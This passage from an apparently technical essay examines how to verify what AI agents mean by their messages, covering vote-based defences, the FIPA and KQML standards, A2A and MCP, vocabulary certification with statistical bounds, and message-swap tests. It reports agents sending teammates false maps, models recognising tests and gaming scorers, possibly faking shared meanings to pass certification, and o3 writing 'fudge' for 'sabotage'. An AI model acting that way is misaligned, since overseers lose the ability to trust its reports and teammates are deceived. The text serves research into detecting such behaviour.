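Sun and colleagues tested pairs in two simulations, one with nine agents looking for food and one with ten managing stocks of goods. With one or two false messages, the defended agents earned about as much as they did without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer held, but they still did better than undefended agents. Under strong attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate.

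Training against attackers did not help in these simulations, although it had worked very well for Tu and colleagues. The likely reason is that their attacker could make only small changes, which a network can learn to tolerate. Training can't prepare a network in the same way for messages that may contain anything.

Voting requires extra computation, since the agent has to work out an action for each of the 45 pairs of messages. It can use a random sample of the pairs instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. A more basic limitation is that each vote is based on only two messages, which is not enough information when a decision depends on combining three agents' observations.

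The method also assumes that honest messages overlap, so that different pairs lead to similar actions. Suppose all ten messages are honest, but only one sender can see a pedestrian. Its message is in only nine of the 45 pairs. Those nine pairs vote to brake, but the other 36 vote to drive on, so the car drives on. This result still meets the condition for the guarantee, because clean pairs voted for it.

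Drift can defeat the vote in two ways. If all the senders change their usage together and the receiver does not, the receiver will misread every pair in the same direction, and the vote may be unanimous. If only one sender drifts, its message counts as another false one, even though nobody has tampered with it. If there are also two attackers, three of the ten messages are false, so only 21 of the 45 pairs are clean and the guarantee for quantities is lost.

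## Checking what a message means

A receiver can misread every message even when signatures and votes both work, because neither depends on what the messages mean. Checking the meaning requires a standard that someone outside the conversation can apply. In the 1990s, the designers of the first common languages for software agents tried to provide such a standard by defining each type of message in advance.

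### Messages defined by beliefs

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) grew out of a research effort that the US defence agency DARPA began around 1990. A KQML message has a type, such as "ask-one" or "tell", and content, which can be in any formal language. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) give the example of an agent that asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. The server answers with a "tell" message that gives the price as 14.

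The message types came from speech act theory, which treats informing, requesting and promising as actions. A standard therefore has to specify when a "tell" message counts as telling. KQML at first described its message types only informally. In a later formal version, agent A may tell agent B that X only if A believes X and knows that B wants to settle whether to believe it. Taken literally, this rule stops agents from volunteering information, so Labrou and colleagues suggest a separate message type for that.

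The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, took a similar approach. FIPA (2002) allows agent i to inform agent j of φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ),

where Bᵢφ means that i believes φ, Bifⱼφ means that j has a belief about φ either way, and Uifⱼφ means that j at least leans one way. In words, the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already knows anything about it. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ, but j remains free to doubt it.

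The definition assumes that senders are sincere. In a footnote to a related message type, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but places those cases outside the standard's scope. The selfish agent that sent its teammates false maps would have violated this definition, which would not have helped them detect the deception.

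Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how to tell whether a program follows such a definition. Checking the form of its messages is trivial, but checking their meaning requires showing that the program satisfies the sender's conditions whenever it sends a message, which is a program verification problem. Those conditions involve beliefs, and nobody knew how to identify FIPA's kind of belief in an arbitrary program. For example, a stored value of 1 under the name "rain" could be a belief about the weather, a display setting or something left over from a test.

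Wooldridge replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that is defined for any program. A program knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system where the program is at the same point in its code and has the same memory contents as now. Suppose a program's only variable, w, is 1 exactly when its sensor is wet. If the sensor is wet only when it rains, a program with w = 1 knows that it is raining and may say so. If a garden sprinkler can also wet the sensor, the program no longer knows that it is raining, even though its memory is the same.

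This makes verification possible in principle, but the verifier needs each program's code and a model of every state the system can reach. Rival companies rarely share their code, and nobody can work through all the possible states of a language model with billions of weights. Knowledge of this kind also has to be true, so an honest agent with a faulty sensor would break the rule. Tools that describe a model's internal activity in English don't yet solve the problem, because the descriptions Denamganaï tested had lost most of the detail needed to reject false statements.

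### Public commitments

At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to make one. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, uses this example to argue that communication is public and that its rules should be too. He defines messages by the commitments they create. C(x, y, p) means that agent x commits to agent y that p holds, within some group that both belong to. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh has every message make a claim about the world, a claim about the sender's sincerity and a claim about the sender's standing to send it:

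| Message from x to y | About the world | About sincerity | About standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inform** | p is true | x believes p | x has reason to know p |
| **Promise** | p will happen | x intends p | x can make p happen |
| **Permit** | p may happen | x does not intend to prevent p | x can release y from a duty to avoid p |

Suppose a supplier promises to deliver 50 chips by Friday. On Saturday, anyone with the message log and the delivery records can see whether it kept the promise, without reading its code. The supplier's sincerity is still hard to check. Singh notes that a receiver might catch an insincere sender through contradictory statements, but in general can't determine sincerity safely when agents come from many sources. Yet the supplier owes the chips whatever it intended. If an agent breaks a commitment, further commitments can settle what happens next, such as a refund.

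The claim about standing would have been useful in the Hugging Face incident, where an agent took another's "GO" as permission to attack. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who can make something a foul by saying "foul", which a player can't do. If the agents had used separate message types for permissions and for signals to start, the receiver could have seen which one "GO" was and, if it was a permission, asked where the sender got its authority.

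*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches use public definitions of this kind rather than ones based on beliefs and intentions. But a commitment's content still has to be put into words. The buyer may count chips as delivered when they arrive, while the supplier counts them as delivered when they leave the warehouse. They then agree that the supplier made a promise but disagree about whether it was kept. If the supplier's use of "delivered" drifts from one sense to the other, the logged messages look the same as before.

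### What current protocols specify

The best-known protocols for language-model agents define the meaning of messages less fully than KQML did. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent. The Agentic AI Foundation dates the first stable version of A2A to March 2026. The protocol also gained signed cards then, which show who published a card but not what the publisher means by a phrase like "books flights".

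*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between FIPA, which defined its messages in formal logic, and MCP and A2A, which leave a language model to work out what a description means. With MCP and A2A, developers no longer have to build an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, before two agents can talk. A2A also rules out definitions based on mental states, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans.

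In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols and found that most handle the delivery and format of messages well. Far fewer help agents clear up ambiguity, keep track of shared context or verify that an action matches the request. MCP got no credit for any of these. It can check that a call to a tool named "book_flight" has a date in the right format, but not whether the caller and the tool use the same definition of a booking. A2A got full marks for clarification and context, and partial marks for verification. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based mainly on the specifications.

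*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) is harsher, saying that A2A and MCP standardise the message envelope but do not manage meaning. It makes a similar complaint about FIPA's language. A FIPA message could name the ontology it used, but the name was only a label, and the language provided no way to reconcile different agents' ontologies.

Asking for clarification works when the receiver notices a problem. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a travel agent who hears "Book a flight to Springfield" and asks which Springfield the customer means. But an agent that has always used "high-risk" in a narrow sense won't ask what the term means when told to flag high-risk cases, because the order seems clear to it. FIPA's "not-understood" message had the same weakness, since an agent could send it only when it knew it hadn't understood. Finding the misunderstandings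 that agents miss takes a test that doesn't depend on either agent noticing a problem.

### Stimulus meaning

The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose scepticism about conventions of meaning had prompted Lewis's work, described a test of this sort in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist can't look inside the speaker's head, but can say "gavagai?" on many occasions and note whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of "gavagai" as the stimulations that prompt the speaker to agree, together with those that prompt the speaker to disagree.

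Quine also saw that this leaves the meaning open, since someone who meant "rabbit" and someone who meant "attached part of a rabbit" would give the same answers every time. For machines, the more practical worry is a difference that the test happened to miss. Suppose one agent calls payments suspicious because they are large, and another because they go abroad. If every large payment in the test went abroad and every small one was domestic, the agents will agree throughout the test but disagree later about a large domestic payment.

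In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues turned stimulus meaning into a procedure for certifying words. The procedure requires two agents to apply a word to the same things, but not to represent it in the same way internally.

### Certifying a vocabulary

The procedure tests two agents on one term at a time:

1. Choose a set of events, such as images, transactions or posts, and give each a permanent public identifier so that anyone can look it up.
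2. Ask both agents whether the term applies to each event. Each can assent, dissent or stay neutral.
3. Record every verdict in a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. Count k, the events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and c, the contradictions, where one assented and the other dissented.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. Certify the term if the bound is below a chosen threshold and k is a large enough share of the events on which at least one agent gave a definite answer.
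6. Base any decision on which the agents must agree on certified terms alone. They can still use other words when little is at stake.

The fifth step is necessary because two agents can agree on a small sample by luck. With p̂ = c/k, the Wilson upper bound is

u = [ p̂ + z²/(2k) + z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If there are no contradictions, this simplifies to z²/(k + z²), or about 2.706/(k + 2.706). For 100 comparisons the bound is 2.706/102.706, or about 0.026, and for 40 it is about 0.063. With a threshold of 0.05, the results are:

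| Comparisons | Contradictions | Upper bound | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.063 | No |
| 52 | 0 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | 0.026 | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 100 | 2 | 0.059 | No |
| 400 | 12 | 0.047 | Yes |

The agents in the top row never disagreed, but 40 comparisons are too few to rule out a contradiction rate above 5%. Anyone with the ledger can repeat the calculation and trace each contradiction to the event that caused it.

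The bound is an approximation, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has a probability of 0.95⁵², or about 7%, of passing 52 comparisons without a contradiction. This risk applies to each term separately, so a team that tests 100 terms with rates just above the threshold should expect to certify several of them.

Neutral verdicts leave a bigger gap in the test. Suppose one agent calls 500 events high-risk, while the other agrees on 60 and stays neutral on the remaining 440. The 60 comparisons contain no contradictions, which gives a bound of 0.043. Both agents gave definite answers on 12% of the events, above the 10% minimum that Schoenegger and colleagues used in their simulations. The term therefore passes, although the agents may treat most of the events quite differently. A higher minimum would prevent this but also exclude more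 terms.

Certificates go out of date as agents change, so the procedure periodically recertifies terms by repeating the test with recent events, and removes any that no longer pass. To bring a term back, the agents can renegotiate it. The agent with more definite verdicts on the term sets its meaning, the other agent adopts that meaning, and both take the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues call this only a sketch. Having more definite verdicts doesn't make an agent right, and the agent that sets the meaning could be the one that drifted. An agent could also gain control of a term by giving a definite verdict in every case.

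### How well certification worked

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with six colour words. In each run, they used 400 events for certification and 600 new ones to measure disagreement. They made 5% of all verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest to imitate the random variation of real models.

| How the agents used the words | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Average number certified |
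|---|---|---|---|
| **In the same way** | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| **Differently for some words** | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| **In randomly different ways** | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Most of the remaining 2% is noise. If each agent's verdict flips 1% of the time, two agents with identical meanings contradict each other in about 2% of comparisons. Certification therefore removed nearly all the disagreement that came from differences in meaning. In the bottom row, however, 95 of the 100 runs certified no words, so the 1.8% figure comes from the other five. Certifying no words is the right result for agents that share no meanings, but it leaves them without a vocabulary to communicate with.

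Noise also made the agents reject words whose meanings they shared. In the top row, more than a third of the words failed. With 100 comparisons and a 2% rate of accidental contradictions, a good word has only about a 40% chance of passing, because two contradictions are enough to fail it. With 400 comparisons, it can have up to 12 contradictions and still pass, which happens about 94% of the time, so more thorough testing protects useful words as well as catching bad ones.

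The researchers also changed what one agent meant by its words partway through a simulation. When the agents kept using the old certificates, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification brought disagreement back to about 2% but reduced the average vocabulary from 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation brought the vocabulary back up to 4.0 words.

In a test with language models, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to moderate online content. Each copy learned from 150 examples, with the labels in different proportions, so they developed different policies. With a threshold of 0.06, two of the six terms passed. Disagreement on new events fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with only those two.

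The result is in the expected direction, but the test was small. It used 50 new events, which allow at most 100 comparisons for two terms, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. The test does show that the procedure runs on real language models.

### What a smaller vocabulary leaves out

The terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. A moderation team limited to certified terms could no longer distinguish a scam from a threat or ask someone to escalate a case. Six yes-or-no terms can separate up to 64 kinds of post, while two can separate at most four.

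Agents can always reduce disagreement by saying less, so a low rate of contradiction isn't enough to show that a vocabulary is useful. The smaller vocabulary may be safe but slow if the agents now send every difficult case to a person. If they instead keep making the same kinds of decisions with less information, those decisions may get worse even as contradictions become rarer. The experiments measured disagreement but did not measure the quality of the decisions.

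Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds between 0.02 and 0.05 where safety is critical, and between 0.10 and 0.20 for exploratory work. Stricter thresholds require more evidence. At 0.02, a term needs at least 133 comparisons without a contradiction. Rare terms may never get that many, and some of them, such as the names of unusual emergencies, are the terms agents most need to understand.

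### Phrases, contexts and larger teams

Certifying each word separately doesn't show that agents agree on phrases. Two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". Testing phrases directly would work for a few important ones, but 100 words can form 10,000 two-word phrases, and testing them all would take 520,000 comparisons at the minimum of 52 each.

The guarantee also applies to each term separately, not to a decision that uses several. If a decision depends on ten terms and the agents contradict each other on each term 2% of the time, they will disagree about at least one term in about 18% of cases (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the contradictions are independent. Whether a disagreement changes the decision depends on the rule the agents follow.

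A low overall rate of disagreement can hide serious disagreement in one context. Suppose the agents make 400 comparisons for "sensitive", of which 380 concern medical records and 20 concern politics. They agree on every medical record but contradict each other on 12 of the 20 political cases, and the term still passes with a bound of 0.047. Schoenegger and colleagues say the method suits uses where the sample covers the relevant contexts well. A separate certificate for each context would reveal the problem, but someone has to know in advance which contexts matter.

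Their procedure compares two agents, so a team has to compare every pair. If agent 2 stays neutral on 30% of events and agrees with agents 1 and 3 on the rest, it contradicts neither of them, but they may still contradict each other on all of that 30%. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but each agent needs to judge the events only once, because a program can make all the comparisons from the ledger. The larger drawback is a smaller shared vocabulary, since a term that fails for any pair isn't safe for the whole team.

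Two agents can also drift to the same new meaning and still pass the check. If both come to use "harmless" for anything below a certain price, they agree perfectly but mislead a person who reads their messages. The remedy is to have a person judge the events too, which would have caught both the swap of m1 and m2 in the signalling game and the misleading use of "cold read".

### Agents that recognise the test

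The procedure assumes that agents use the words in the test the same way they use them in their actual tasks. This is FIPA's sincerity assumption, applied to the test instead of to every message. An agent could pretend to share a meaning, get the term certified, and exploit the difference later.

Schoenegger and colleagues thought this was probably beyond the models of early 2026. The agent would have to recognise the certification test, foresee how its answers would affect what it could do later, keep up the pretence across all the events, and then switch back. They suggested unpredictable test times and hidden test events as safeguards for more capable agents.

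Evidence from later in the year makes their confidence look premature. Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. The agents on the ExploitGym board knew they were in an evaluation and planned around how they expected the scorer to treat their answers. Such planning is a large part of the deception that Schoenegger and colleagues describe, although the agents were not faking the meanings of words.

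An agent could pass a check on what its words mean and still use them differently with its team, even without intending to deceive anyone. People who use "literally" loosely in conversation can still define it correctly in an exam. Similarly, a model might use words more conventionally whenever it notices a quiz, then go back to its team's usage. A question about whether "high-risk" applies to case 212 looks very much like a quiz, so it could prompt this change.

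One way around this is to take the verdicts from the agents' ordinary work. The examiner would search the logs for times when each agent used the term and compare the information each had at the time. The agents would then have no quiz to recognise. But two agents seldom judge the same event at work, so the examiner would have fewer comparisons to make. An agent's silence about a term is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have thought the term didn't apply or may have had no reason to mention it.

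Certification also can't detect a lie told in a shared code. The sexton and Revere may agree on what every lantern signal means during a test, but the sexton can still hang one lantern, the signal for land, when the soldiers come by sea.

### Translating an invented code

Certification tests whether agents agree on known terms. When agents have invented their own symbols, an observer first needs some idea of what the symbols mean. *Translating Neuralese* (Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein, 2017) proposes a way to translate messages between neural networks into English. It counts a message and an English phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

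Suppose records of what the sender saw, and of what people said in the same situations, give these probabilities:

| Message | Drizzle | Downpour | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's "X7"** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **"Light rain"** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **"Heavy rain"** | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of "X7" from "light rain" is about 0.04 bits, and from "heavy rain" about 0.90 bits, so "light rain" is the better translation. The lists of probabilities are the informational content that Shea and colleagues distinguish from functional content. Andreas and colleagues also reported that agents and people who communicated through such a translation earned nearly as much reward as players who shared a language.

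This kind of translation always finds a closest phrase, even when none fits well, as may be true of the codes in the photograph game. A large remaining divergence suggests that no English phrase matches well. But if the observer lists only weather states, the observer can't tell from the divergence that "X7" also depends on the time of day.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Itay Levy, Orr Paradise and colleagues took methods for translating between human languages without matching pairs of sentences and applied them to codes developed by agents. They found that the codes were easier to translate when the agents' task involved more varied material. These methods depend heavily on the two languages having similar patterns. If two symbols occur in exactly the same patterns, patterns alone can't show which is which, just as nothing about message A in Lewis's game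 suits it to state 1.

Schoenegger and colleagues cite both papers and consider translation into human language still unreliable, which is one reason they certify words instead. Like a certificate, a translation can also go out of date. If the agents keep learning, the dictionary an observer made last month may describe a code they no longer use.

### Swapping messages

An experimenter can test any proposed translation, as suggested for "cold read", by replacing the original message with it and checking whether the receiver still acts the same way.

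Schoenegger and colleagues mention a case that would suit such a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. In ordinary English, "fudge" means to be evasive or imprecise, so a person might read the word as an admission of careless work. A researcher could stop the model just after it wrote "fudge", replace the word with "sabotage" or "estimate roughly", and let it continue many times from each version.

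Suppose the model damages its work in 80 of 100 continuations after "fudge", 78 after "sabotage" and 35 after "estimate roughly". These results would support "sabotage" as the translation of "fudge". The last figure is essential because if it were also about 80, the choice of word would have little effect and any translation would appear to work. The 95% margin of error on the difference between 80 and 78 is about 11 percentage points, so "fudge" and "sabotage" could still have somewhat different effects. Halving the margin would take four times as many continuations.

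Swapping a message tests only what it means to the receiver. To test what it means to the sender, the experimenter has to change what the sender observes and check whether its message changes.

Receivers find swap tests harder to recognise than certification questions, because the work looks ordinary and only one message has changed. A clumsy replacement may still seem out of character for its sender, and the receiver may react to that oddity instead of the meaning. Testing the receiver with several paraphrases helps to distinguish the two reactions.

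The experimenter must also be able to rerun the receiver from the same point, with the same context and memory. A developer can do this with its own agents, but an outsider who deals with another company's agent through A2A normally can't. The reruns need simulated tools, because otherwise an agent that receives the same payment order 100 times may make 100 real payments. Realistic simulations take work to build, and an agent that notices the tools are fake will recognise that it is being tested.
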